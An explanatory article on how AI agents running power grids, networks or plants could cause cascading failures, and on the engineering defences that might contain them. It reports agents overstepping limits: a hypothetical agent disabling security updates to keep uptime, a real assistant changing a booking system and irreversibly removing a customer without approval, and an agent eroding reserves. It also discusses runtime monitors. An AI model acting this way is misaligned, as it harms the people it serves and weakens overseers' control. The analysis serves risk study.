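# Cascading infrastructure damage from AI agents with operational control

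## How infrastructure is run and how a failure spreads

Cascading infrastructure damage from AI agents is a threat scenario in AI safety. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. In the scenario, such agents run power grids, computer networks, logistics or industrial plants. One agent takes an action that makes sense for the equipment it manages but weakens something elsewhere, and failures spread until a region loses electricity or a network stops carrying traffic. The scenario involves no attacker, and the agent is not seeking power.

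The scenario depends on agents having operational control, which is the ability to change the state of a running system by opening a circuit breaker, altering a setpoint (the temperature or pressure that a controller holds) or pushing a configuration. An agent that only drafts reports for a control room doesn't have this ability. Some people expect serious collapses if agents are given operational control. Others expect the defences that engineers already build around unreliable equipment and fallible staff to contain agents' mistakes too. There is also an argument that collapses would be rarer under AI control than they are now.

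### The layers of a power grid

Large amounts of electricity are hard to store cheaply, so power stations have to produce it at the moment customers use it. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), an introduction by staff of the US federal energy regulator, explains that alternating current flows along every available path from generator to customer, and that no one can direct it with a valve. Grids therefore have several layers of control, and the fast ones act without people.

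Protection acts fastest. A protection relay is an automatic device that disconnects grid equipment within a fraction of a second when readings pass a set limit. Engineers measure this time in cycles of the current, each of which lasts a sixtieth of a second in North America. Many relays reconnect the line after a short delay, in case the fault was temporary, such as a lightning strike. If the fault is still there, they disconnect the line again and leave it off. If the first relay does not clear the fault, a back-up relay acts slightly later and may disconnect a larger piece of the grid. A relay protects its own equipment, even when the rest of the grid badly needs that line.

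Next comes frequency. All the large turbines on an interconnected grid turn in step, at 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. When a big power station drops out, demand exceeds supply and the turbines slow down. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), from the body that writes North America's grid reliability standards, gives the timetable of what follows:

- In the first 12 seconds or so, the momentum of the spinning machines slows the fall.
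- Governors, which work like cruise control in a car, feed more steam or water to the turbines. They start within seconds, and NERC assigns this stage to the period from 10 to 60 seconds. They stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to normal.
- Automatic generation control, a central program that collects readings every two to six seconds, restores the frequency over one to ten minutes by adjusting power stations.

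That central program controls its area using a single number, the area control error. A simplified formula for it is (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10*B* × (actual frequency − 60), where *B*, a negative number, is the area's agreed share in supporting the frequency. In NERC's worked example, an area has bought 300 megawatts but is drawing 310, *B* is −50 megawatts per 0.1 hertz, and the frequency is slightly high at 60.01 hertz. The error is −10 + 5 = −5 megawatts, so the area should generate 5 megawatts more, even though the grid as a whole already has slightly too much power. This works very well most of the time, but it shows that much of a grid's control already relies on local targets that only approximate what the whole grid needs.

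Dispatch, the decision about which power stations run and at what output, works over ten minutes to hours. Human operators supervise it, switch lines, telephone neighbouring operators and order changes in output. They follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after losing any single component. After a failure, according to FERC, they have at most 30 minutes to bring the grid back within normal limits and make it able to survive the next loss. Planning is the slowest, covering periods from the next day to many years ahead.

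Two measures remain if these layers fall short. Load shedding is deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid, and relays do it automatically if the frequency falls far enough. Black start is restarting a grid that has lost power, using the few power stations that can start without outside electricity.

### The same layers elsewhere

Other infrastructure has a similar arrangement. In the table, the grid times follow NERC and FERC, and the rest are rough orders of magnitude.

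| Layer | Power grid | Cloud network | Chemical plant | Logistics chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Relays: fractions of a second | Health checks that drop a failed server: seconds | Emergency shutdown: under a second to seconds | Emergency stops on conveyors and vehicles: under a second |
| Automatic regulation | Governors and generation control: seconds to 10 minutes | Load balancing, automatic scaling: seconds to minutes | Controllers for temperature, pressure and flow: under a second to minutes | Routing of parcels inside a warehouse: seconds to minutes |
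| Dispatch | Output orders: 10 minutes to hours | Configuration rollouts: minutes to hours | Plant-wide supervision: minutes to hours | Assigning orders and trucks: minutes to hours |
| People | Control room: minutes, with a 30-minute limit | On-call engineers: minutes to hours | Plant operators: minutes | Dispatchers: minutes to hours |
| Planning | Next day to many years | Weeks to years | Days to years | Weeks to years |

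A chemical plant runs on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers usually describe the plant's systems with the Purdue Model, which goes from sensors and valves at level 0, through local controllers, local supervision and site-wide supervision, to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive machine learning is typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at the business levels, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in six other countries.

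Plants also rely on interlocks, which are mechanisms separate from the main controller that block a dangerous action or state, for instance by keeping a valve shut while a vessel is under pressure. Runtime assurance is a more flexible version. Engineers define a safety envelope in advance, the set of system states or commands they have declared safe. During operation, a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller and overrides it before it leaves that envelope.

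A cloud network's control plane is the software that configures and directs the network, separate from the machines that carry its traffic. A wrong instruction there can reach thousands of machines within seconds. The blast radius of an action or fault is the share of the system it can reach, and engineers try to keep it small, often by sending each change to a few machines first. Networks are also prone to metastable failure, an overload that keeps itself going after its trigger is gone. For example, when a server slows down for a minute, its clients may give up waiting and resend their requests, and the extra requests can keep the server overloaded long after the original fault has cleared.

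A failure usually takes longer to spread through a logistics chain. If a truck fails to arrive, the shop sells from its stockroom, and several days may pass before anyone notices a gap on the shelf.

### How failures spread

That stockroom provides slack, which loosens coupling. Coupling is how strongly and quickly a change in one part of a system affects another, and it is tight where there is little slack or delay. Power grids are among the most tightly coupled systems people have built, because when a line goes out of service, its flow moves to the remaining lines at once. A cascade is a sequence in which each failure raises the chance of the next, so that the total damage far exceeds the first fault. Researchers have mathematical models of how much coupling a cascade requires, but simple arithmetic is enough to show the mechanism.

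Suppose four lines carry power into a city, and when one fails, its flow splits evenly among the others. (Real flows depend on the electrical properties of each line.) Line A is running hot, and an operator asks an agent to reduce its load. The agent moves 24 megawatts from A to its neighbour B, then confirms that every line is within its limit.

| Line | Limit (MW) | Before | After the agent's move | If C then fails |
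|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 84 | 60 | 74 |
| B | 75 | 42 | 66 | 80 |
| C | 90 | 42 | 42 | out |
| D | 90 | 42 | 42 | 56 |

Before the move, this small grid could lose any one line and keep running, but now losing C would black out the city. If C fails, B exceeds its limit and its relay disconnects it. B's 80 megawatts then split between A and D, which rise to 114 and 96. Both trip as well, and the city loses power even though every relay worked as designed.

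A "locally sensible" action here solves the problem the agent was given and passes the agent's check, but makes the whole system more fragile. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) makes the same point more generally, that good behaviour by the components does not guarantee good behaviour by the system. An agent that had also tested the loss of each line would have rejected the move, so the outcome depends heavily on what the agent checks and how much of the grid it can see.

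Human operators have made this kind of mistake on a large scale. On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid company E.ON Netz switched off a double high-voltage line so that a ship could travel down the river Ems to the sea. The power moved to other lines, including one that connected E.ON's grid to that of its neighbour RWE. According to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, the current on the connecting line passed RWE's warning level of 1,795 amperes shortly after 22:05, and RWE telephoned to ask for urgent action. E.ON's dispatchers were in a hurry and, without running a calculation first, joined two busbars, the heavy conductors where lines meet inside a substation. They expected this to lower the current by about 80 amperes, but later simulations showed that it raised the current by 67 amperes.

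The line tripped at once. Other lines then tripped across the continent, the European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. According to E.ON, its dispatchers had not known that the relay at RWE's end of the line would trip at 2,100 amperes, while the relay at their own end was set to 3,000. The slower layers then brought the grid back. Reserves and load shedding returned the frequency to normal within about 20 minutes in the areas short of power, and operators restored normal conditions in every country in less than two hours.

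No AI was involved. Software could have run the missing calculation before anyone switched the busbars, but it would still have needed the right relay setting from another company to determine how close the line was to tripping.

### What an AI agent adds to older automation

Relays and governors have acted without human approval for generations. Most of these older automatic controls follow fixed rules. CISA's examples include ladder logic, the rule diagrams that engineers program into industrial controllers, and some emergency shutdown systems. In an HSToday opinion column, *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, Mark Bailey describes the rules of a decade ago as having the form "if demand spikes, open this circuit". An engineer can read such a rule, test it against a list of cases and know what the device will do.

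An agent starts from a goal and works out the steps itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, lists four ways agents differ from earlier language-model systems: they accomplish underspecified objectives, act autonomously, behave in a goal-directed way and make long-term plans. A typical goal in the guidance is to "minimise downtime for this server", which doesn't specify how the agent should do it.

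*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, describes GridDebugAgent, a research prototype that gives a language model tools for adjusting generation, cutting load, switching lines and controlling voltage. The agent receives a network with a problem, such as a line loaded above its capacity or a voltage more than 5% from normal. It picks an action, such as disconnecting a line, calculates the new power flows, checks for remaining violations and tries again if it finds any. The tests covered 39 failure scenarios on simulated networks with 14, 30 and 57 connection points, far fewer than a national grid has. *Grid-Agent* (2025) presents a similar system as exploratory work and puts the agent's reasoning and planning ahead of proving that its control actions are the best available.

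An agent can act in situations nobody wrote a rule for, such as a storm that takes out a combination of power lines no planner considered, but nobody has tested its response to them either. How much this matters depends on how much authority the agent has. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, ranks them by autonomy, from copilots that only advise to controllers that act on their own. At low levels of autonomy, the main harms are wasted time and misleading explanations. At higher levels, they are unsafe changes and late rollbacks. The survey presents this as a qualitative rule and has not measured it.

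### Attacks, power-seeking and broken parts

Several other dangers can cause the same blackout. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, sorts AI risks partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, the user intends it. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm. The paper's example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a line in need of maintenance and burns it out. Structural risks arise from interactions between many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. The scenario here covers mistakes and those structural risks in which several agents each act reasonably but together cause a collapse.

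Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary. But they count an incident as severe only if it does significant harm to humanity, and a regional blackout lasting a few hours would fall far short of that.

In a cyberattack, someone chooses the target and the timing, and can look for the combination of failures that does the most damage. An agent's errors are not planned this way, so the worst combinations should be less likely. But the agent has valid credentials and issues normal kinds of commands, so security tools that look for intruders may not detect a problem. Deliberately feeding an agent false readings to make it cut the power is an attack, even if the agent itself opens the breaker.

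The line between this scenario and misalignment is less clear. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical agent that is told to maximise uptime and disables security updates because they require a reboot. That agent belongs in this scenario because it is not gathering resources or resisting shutdown. But if it understood enough to know that its operators would object, Shah and colleagues would call the same act misalignment. The scenario excludes agents that seek control for its own sake or cause a blackout as a means to some further end.

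Grids are best prepared for ordinary component failures. Under the N-1 rule, if one component fails, such as a transformer, the rest must be able to carry the load. An agent can undermine this protection in two ways. It can use up the margin in advance, as with lines A and B, leaving none for the next routine fault. Copies of the same agent at many sites can also make the same mistake within the same minute, and the N-1 rule only covers the loss of one component at a time.

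## The case that agents could bring down infrastructure while pursuing ordinary goals

People who take this danger seriously expect small faults and reasonable decisions to eventually combine in a way nobody anticipated, without an agent doing anything outrageous. The idea comes from the study of industrial accidents and is older than AI agents.

### Normal accidents

In 1979, more than half of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a position paper on the accident and later published a general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated in 1999).

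Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's work describes the Three Mile Island accident. Two cooling pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of leaked water had caused a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but someone had closed their valves during maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it and then stuck open. A control panel light seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators then followed their training and cut back the emergency water supply, which made the accident worse. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes.

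The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures on its own. Perrow argues that the accident came from how the failures interacted, and that the plant was prone to such accidents because it had both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that failures can combine in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot understand in time. In Perrow's account, a plant with both properties will eventually have an accident that defeats its safeguards, even if everyone is careful. He calls such accidents "normal", but adds that this is "not a statement of frequency", and they may be very rare.

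People usually respond to an accident by adding alarms and back-ups. Perrow argues that this can backfire, because each new device can itself fail and adds another part that other failures can interact with. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, reports that one of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow's book also cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, on failures that disable several components at once. Hagen found that the spare components engineers had added as their main defense against these failures were also the main source of the problem.

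Perrow's theory of normal accidents is hard to test because it predicts an accident eventually but gives no rate, so ten years without one are consistent with it. Perrow also applies the term more narrowly than many people who borrow it. Perrow (2012), *Getting to Catastrophe*, does not count the disasters at Chernobyl, Bhopal and Fukushima as normal accidents, because managers there ignored warnings or neglected safety. Risky systems can also be made safer. Air traffic controllers loosened the coupling in their system with separation rules and narrow flight routes, and Perrow recommends building systems from modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the next.

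*Keeping the Lights On* (Brown, 2018) classes power grids as tightly coupled, which meets half of Perrow's test. Agents bear on the other half, interactive complexity. Perrow's encyclopedia entry lists the marks of a complex system, including multiple interacting controls, feedback loops, indirect information and limited understanding. An agent that manages batteries adds another control that acts on grid frequency alongside the governors. It gets information about the grid only through sensor readings, and engineers understand its decisions less well than they understand a fixed rule. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) applies the theory directly to AI in critical infrastructure, and adds that systems trained on historical data often cope badly with events unlike any in that data. If this is right, agents make a grid more complex without loosening its coupling.

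### Many agents that all work as intended

Perrow's accidents begin with something breaking or someone making a mistake, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a group of AI agents can cause serious harm even when each works as intended. Two of the risk factors it describes, network effects and destabilising dynamics, matter most for infrastructure.

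A network effect is a change in a whole network's behaviour that results from small changes in its parts or connections. Hammond and colleagues expect networks to grow larger as AI agents take over roles from people, because software is easy to copy. They also expect networks to run faster, and to have more connections because a general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of partner. Errors may then build up as they travel. In one of their experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, and the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. That model is now very old and the task was far from grid control, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how large the effect would be.

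Hammond and colleagues also warn that many agents will probably run on a few underlying models and so share their weaknesses. If twenty grid companies buy agents from different vendors that all build on the same model, the agents may all misread the same unusual situation. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists shared blind spots among the ways groups of agents fail, and points out that testing agents individually does not detect such problems.

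Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep responding to one another. The arithmetic of the simplest case is short. Suppose a grid is short of *x* megawatts, and *n* agents each add a fraction *g* of the shortage they see, unaware of the others. After one round the shortage is

(1 − *ng*) × *x*

When *g* is one half, one agent halves the shortage and two agents remove it. Five agents respond to a shortage of 100 megawatts by adding 250, which leaves a surplus of 150. In the next round they remove 375, which leaves the grid 225 megawatts short. The swings grow whenever *ng*, the number of agents times *g*, is above 2, even though each agent would pass a test on its own.

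Grid operators avoid this by agreeing in advance on each area's share of the response, which is the purpose of *B* in the formula for area control error. Agents that belong to different companies and adjust their own strategies may have no such agreement. Learning can also make their behavior unstable. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a standard method by which software learns from rewards. Under modest conditions, it always leads a single agent to the best strategy, but several agents with partly conflicting aims can cycle through strategies in response to one another and never settle.

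The best-known real case cited for this risk is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms were reacting to one another's sales faster than people could follow. Later studies concluded that the algorithms contributed to the crash but did not start it. The crash is a useful precedent for speed, but the danger to power grids is greater in one respect, because a grid has to stay in balance the whole time, whereas an exchange can pause trading, as one did that day.

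Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning each agent with its owner's wishes is not enough, which sets this view apart from most work on AI safety. Capable agents with very similar objectives can still produce disastrous results together. For example, *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) describes how agents bidding in an energy market, each only trying to get a good price, could overload the control software beneath them and destabilise the physical grid. Darius and colleagues add that agents on a smart grid may develop their own ways of signalling to one another, which would leave engineers unable to tell how the agents coordinate or when they will stop.

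Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for these dynamics comes from small, abstract games with simple learning software. They knew of no case of chaotic behaviour, in which tiny initial differences lead to completely different outcomes, among the most advanced AI systems of early 2025. Their argument shows that well-behaved agents can destabilise a shared system, but not how often real ones would.

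### Warnings from governments and a consultancy

Government agencies have begun to use similar reasoning. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warn that agentic systems often consist of tightly coupled parts, so a subtle incompatibility can bring down the whole system. In one of their hypothetical cases, a small flaw makes a group of agents repeatedly plan the same work and pass unclear tasks to one another. The extra messages strain the computers, parts of the system fail, and some agents produce false outputs that others accept as true. This resembles a metastable failure because the agents generate the overload themselves. However, the guidance covers office and business computing and recommends agents only for low-risk tasks, and the case ends with a malicious or misconfigured tool. It therefore supports the claim that groups of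 agents can fail in a cascade, but only indirectly supports the claim that they could bring down a power grid.

In February 2026, the business consultancy Gartner (2026) went much further, predicting that a misconfigured AI system will cause a G20 country to lose national critical infrastructure by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster expects that the next great failure may come from "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". In Gartner's example, a forecasting model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off power to whole regions. The mechanism is plausible, and automated updates and configuration changes have caused large outages before. But the forecast has critics, and it is best read as a consultancy's opinion because the announcement gives no probability or method.

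Gartner's example also differs from what Perrow and Hammond describe. A misplaced decimal is a single, preventable error, which Perrow would call a component failure accident. Such accidents are much more common than what he calls normal accidents, and ordinary testing should catch many of them. Showing that agents make collapse hard to prevent would require a case in which no single part is obviously wrong.

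### How saving money on reserves could cause a blackout

Suppose an agent schedules power stations for a region that uses 6,000 megawatts. Its operator tells it to cut the cost of reserves, the spare capacity that covers sudden losses of supply. Before each change, the agent checks that reserves are at least as large as the biggest single loss the region could suffer, a simplified version of the N-1 rule. The numbers are invented.

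| The agent's step | Reserves (MW) | Biggest single loss (MW) | Passes the check? | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,400 gas | 600 | Yes | |
| Shut down 400 MW of spare gas plant | 1,000 gas | 600 | Yes | With fewer turbines spinning, frequency falls faster after a loss |
| Replace 400 MW of gas with cheaper contracts for shops' batteries | 600 gas, 400 batteries | 600 | Yes | Copies of one vendor's agent run all the batteries |
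| Import more cheap power over a single line | 600 gas, 400 batteries | 900 | Yes | The margin is down to 100 MW |

Each of these steps is defensible. The region began with more than twice the reserves it needed, and batteries can respond faster than gas turbines. A human scheduler under pressure to save money might well do the same. But the agent can do it faster, and it will keep finding savings in whatever the check does not count. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls this over-optimisation and warns that it can lead agents to act unsafely if nobody enforces clear boundaries.

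Then, on a sunny afternoon, the import line fails.

1. The region is suddenly short of 900 megawatts. Frequency falls faster than it would have with the old gas plants running.
2. The remaining gas plants begin to raise their output, and will eventually add 600 megawatts.
3. The battery agents exist mainly to keep shops' freezers running through a power cut. They detect a disturbance and use a clause in their contracts that lets them put their own site first. They withhold their 400 megawatts and draw another 200 to top up. Even with the gas plants at full output, the region would now be 500 megawatts short.
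4. Solar farms disconnect because the frequency has left the range their equipment accepts. The shortage grows to 800 megawatts.
5. Load-shedding relays cut off neighbourhoods that planners expected to be using 900 megawatts. Rooftop solar panels were supplying much of that demand, so the cut saves only 500. The region is still 300 megawatts short.
6. Frequency keeps falling. The remaining power stations disconnect to protect their turbines, and the region goes dark.

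The battery agents are an imagined example. The whole sequence could take less than a minute, and much of the damage comes from devices protecting the equipment or customers they are responsible for. Iowa State University quotes Ian Dobson, who studies grid cascades, on this trade-off: "if you disconnect enough things, you get a blackout". *SoK: How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure*, a review from August 2026, includes among its research questions when AI systems meant for protection make cascades worse.

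The agent's check was far too simple, as a good engineer could point out. A full simulation would have included the solar farms and the rooftop panels, and a test of the battery contracts would have exposed the clause. Each gap has a fairly obvious repair. Perrow's side would reply that the gaps are obvious only once someone has described them, and that the next blackout would come from a different combination of gaps. Much of the disagreement about this scenario is about whether engineers can find such combinations faster than agents create them.

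### What has to be true

The blackout depended on several conditions, and changing any of them could have stopped it or made it much smaller. The general argument draws its five premises from these conditions.

The system must be coupled tightly enough that a loss in one place pushes other equipment past its limits. In the example, everything shares one frequency, so the effects reach every device in the region at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), in analyzing how local failures might become global, points out that a connection alone does not prove that a failure will spread this way. The connection also has to carry the disturbance past the barriers in its way.

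An agent pursuing an ordinary goal could bring down infrastructure if it had enough access and used it recklessly. Here, "recklessly" means taking a risky or irreversible step without asking, but with no bad intent. A cautious agent would have asked the operator before cutting the margin to 100 megawatts, and even a reckless agent could not have cut it without operational control. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a small real case in which an agent had enough access and used it recklessly. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had approved neither the method nor its effect on the other customer.

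The argument requires that people have too little time to act. In the example, they could step in during the days or weeks in which the reserves shrink, or in the minute after the line fails. Supporters have to explain why people would miss both chances. A minute is easy to miss because it is so short. To explain how people could also miss the earlier chance, supporters can point to Three Mile Island, where operators had over two hours to close off a stuck valve but misinterpreted their instruments.

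The limits around the agent also have to fail. Here every step passed the reserve check, and load shedding, which does not depend on any agent, removed less demand than planners expected.

Finally, the damage has to last. In the example it does not, because the relays disconnected the power stations before their turbines broke. Operators could begin a black start that evening, and most customers might have power the next day. Lasting damage would require, for example, burnt-out transformers that take a long time to replace, or a restart that keeps failing because the control rooms have lost their communications.

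An outage needs only the first four, but a catastrophe (an event that kills very large numbers of people) needs all five, most of them in a stronger form.

| Premise | For a regional outage | For a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Enough coupling | Within one grid or network | Also between sectors, such as power, water and communications |
| Access joined to reckless behaviour | One well-placed agent may be enough | Agents at many sites, or one with very wide control |
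| Too little time for people to act | During the first seconds or minutes | Emergency measures also come too late over the following days |
| Limits that fail to contain the agent | In one region, once | In many places or several independent layers |
| Damage that lasts | Not needed | Needed, for weeks or longer |

Gartner's forecast uses the word "national" but describes an outage, and Perrow's theory by itself supports nothing worse. In his encyclopedia entry, Perrow stresses how hard it is to have a catastrophe. After the Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people in India in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became another Bhopal, because other conditions were missing, such as the right wind or a crowded neighbourhood with no warning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that spare equipment,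 emergency services, skilled staff and alternative suppliers can all keep a severe infrastructure disruption from growing.

This makes the case for outages much stronger than the case for catastrophe. But the premises aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities would give the wrong estimate of the risk. Tight coupling leaves people less time to intervene. If many sites run the same model, one error can reach all of them and disable the back-ups that were supposed to cover for each other.

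## The case that engineered defences would contain such failures

Sceptics accept that AI agents will make mistakes, including some that nobody foresees, but they doubt that these mistakes would spread far. Lightning, worn valves and tired operators already disturb infrastructure often, and engineers have spent decades building systems that keep running anyway. In this view, an agent is one more unreliable part, and many defences against unreliable parts work whatever caused the fault.

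### Organisations that rarely fail

Some of this confidence comes from research that began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley. Karlene Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that Karl Weick soon joined the original group of Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and herself. They studied organisations that do dangerous, highly technical work under time pressure and almost never have a serious accident. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) names three: US air traffic control, flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, and the management of Pacific Gas & Electric's power grid.

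The carriers are the group's most detailed example. A landing plane hooks a cable stretched across the deck, and for each landing the crew must set four engines to suit the plane's weight and speed. An engine set for too heavy a plane can tear the hook off, and one set for too light a plane can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 of these landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Rochlin and colleagues estimate, partly from the memories of experienced crew, that about one setting in a million across the fleet is wrong, goes uncorrected and has serious consequences.

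They credit several practices. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, and up to a dozen people listen in for anything unexpected. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and faces no penalty for being wrong. Teams normally work below capacity so that they can take over if another team fails, much like the N-1 rule applied to people. Training is continuous because almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months. The Navy is also slow to change methods that work, and in 1987 its radar operators still logged data in grease pencil.

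Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned such findings into five principles. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists them as paying attention to weak signals, avoiding extreme simplification, staying close to daily operations, preparing to recover from failures and deferring to expertise. By contrast, before the space shuttle Columbia broke up, senior NASA managers dismissed evidence that foam had struck it, because debris had hit shuttles many times before. A grid company that followed these principles would investigate an agent's odd but harmless switching order instead of waiting for a harmful one.

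However, an aircraft carrier's cross-checks require many trained people, and companies often buy automation to employ fewer. Rochlin and colleagues themselves warn that stable, unchallenging work makes staff complacent, and supervising an agent that is nearly always right could easily become that kind of work.

### Why independent layers help, and when they don't

The engineering argument depends less on alert staff. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), chemical engineers take one possible accident, list the safeguards that could each stop it, and multiply together the chances that each one fails. Bridges and Dowell, who helped invent the method, estimate with Massello in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (2026) that engineers have probably done several million of these analyses.

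Suppose an agent keeps heating a vessel that is already too hot. An operator who answers an alarm, an automatic shutdown and a pressure relief valve could each prevent an explosion. If each fails once in 100 demands, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

An agent that made this mistake ten times a year would cause an explosion about once in 100,000 years, so the plant can be very safe even with an unsafe agent. According to Kenexis, a safety engineering consultancy, engineers may credit a plant's basic control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. If an agent replaced that system and gave no protection, the calculated risk would rise at most tenfold, as long as the agent did not also create more emergencies.

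But the multiplication is only valid if the layers really are independent. Now suppose that on one demand in 1,000, a single shared fault disables every layer. Each layer on its own still fails once in 100 demands. The chance that all *n* layers fail is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ

where *c* is the chance of the shared fault, 0.001, and *q* is the chance that a layer fails for its own reasons when there is no shared fault, about 0.009.

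| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

With the shared fault, the third layer adds very little protection and the fourth almost none. Ten mistakes a year would now cause an explosion at one plant about once a century. Across 1,000 such plants, that is ten explosions a year, compared with one a century if the layers were independent.

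Engineers sometimes miss faults that safeguards share. Bridges and colleagues have seen companies count one safety system as two, although both halves ran through the same logic unit. Other analyses count two operators from the same shift as separate layers, although the rule is that a work group may count only once per scenario. A closed block valve can stop a relief valve in the same pipe from working. Several companies studied these block valves and found about a 1% to 4% chance that someone had left one closed although it was tagged as sealed open.

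Agents could add new faults that affect several defences at once. One bad sensor might mislead the agent, the alarm and the shutdown system, or the agent might hold a password that lets it change the shutdown settings. By the logic of the work-group rule, a second copy of the same model should not count as a check on the first. A mechanical relief valve avoids these faults because pressure opens it directly, without any signal from software. The sceptics' case is strongest where at least one safeguard like this is beyond the agent's control.

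### The N-1 rule, manual control and slow approval

Power grids have no network-wide equivalent of a relief valve, but the N-1 rule protects them against many single mistakes, such as an agent wrongly disconnecting one line. To keep this protection, a company could add an interlock that stops the agent from opening a second breaker until operators have prepared the grid for the next loss.

Staff can also switch the agent off and run the equipment themselves. Gartner recommends an override that only authorised operators can use. It also recommends testing changes on a digital twin (a software replica of the whole system) and being able to reverse any change made to the AI. Its forecast of a national shutdown is therefore partly a warning about companies that skip these precautions.

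Manual control is less reassuring if people can only stop the system. After ransomware hit the office computers of the US company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, operators halted the pipeline as a precaution, and that shutdown caused the outage. To contain an agent's mistake without an outage, staff need to be able to run the service without the agent, with enough practice to do it well. Bridges and colleagues report that most companies they deal with have no programme for testing how staff respond to critical alarms.

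Slow approval of new equipment also helps. Operators of industrial control systems typically put reliability and safety ahead of rapid software changes, so an agent would probably spend a long time at a few sites before it reached thousands. Engineers could find some of its faults while the potential damage was still limited. This protection weakens if a company approves an agent once and then lets the vendor update its model remotely, because the updated agent may behave differently.

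### Critics of the Gartner forecast

CybersecAsia, a security news site, collected objections to Gartner's forecast from unnamed critics. They complain that Gartner published the forecast in a press release without a transparent method, and that security vendors can easily amplify such claims. They also think the forecast exaggerates the role of AI and overlooks infrastructure operators' existing problems with governance, meaning how a company decides what its software may do and who checks it.

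The specialists the site does name run security companies. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, points to the scripts and service accounts through which AI systems act. Where nobody governs these accounts properly, he warns, "a single misconfiguration can cascade across the environment". Keeper sells access-control software, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the diagnosis is still plausible because an agent can't open a breaker if its account lacks permission.

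This criticism changes the explanation of the danger more than the danger itself. Gartner's example also began with a human configuration error, and both sides expect errors to spread through badly managed automation. Rob Demain, chief executive of e2e-assure, is more worried about the AI itself. He warns that models could become less accurate as conditions change, and that safety checks could be bypassed if AI recommendations override manual ones.

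The sceptics' argument would be stronger if agents had already run physical infrastructure for years without causing a failure. Neither Gartner's announcement of 12 February 2026 nor CybersecAsia's later article names a case in which an AI agent caused a power grid, pipeline or other physical critical infrastructure to fail. CybersecAsia adds that past disruptions have rarely come from AI errors alone. The lack of a named case is weak evidence that no such failure had happened, because neither publication set out to compile a record of incidents. Even if there had been no failures, that would show little about whether the defences work if few agents had yet held operational control.

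### Perrow's and Sagan's replies

Perrow replies to the reliability researchers that good practices cannot remove accidents inherent in a system's design. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) report that Perrow still held this position 25 years after *Normal Accidents*. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow adds that tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre, where people can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions by the staff closest to the fault, because only they can work out what is happening. Perrow thinks it may be impossible to organise for both at once.

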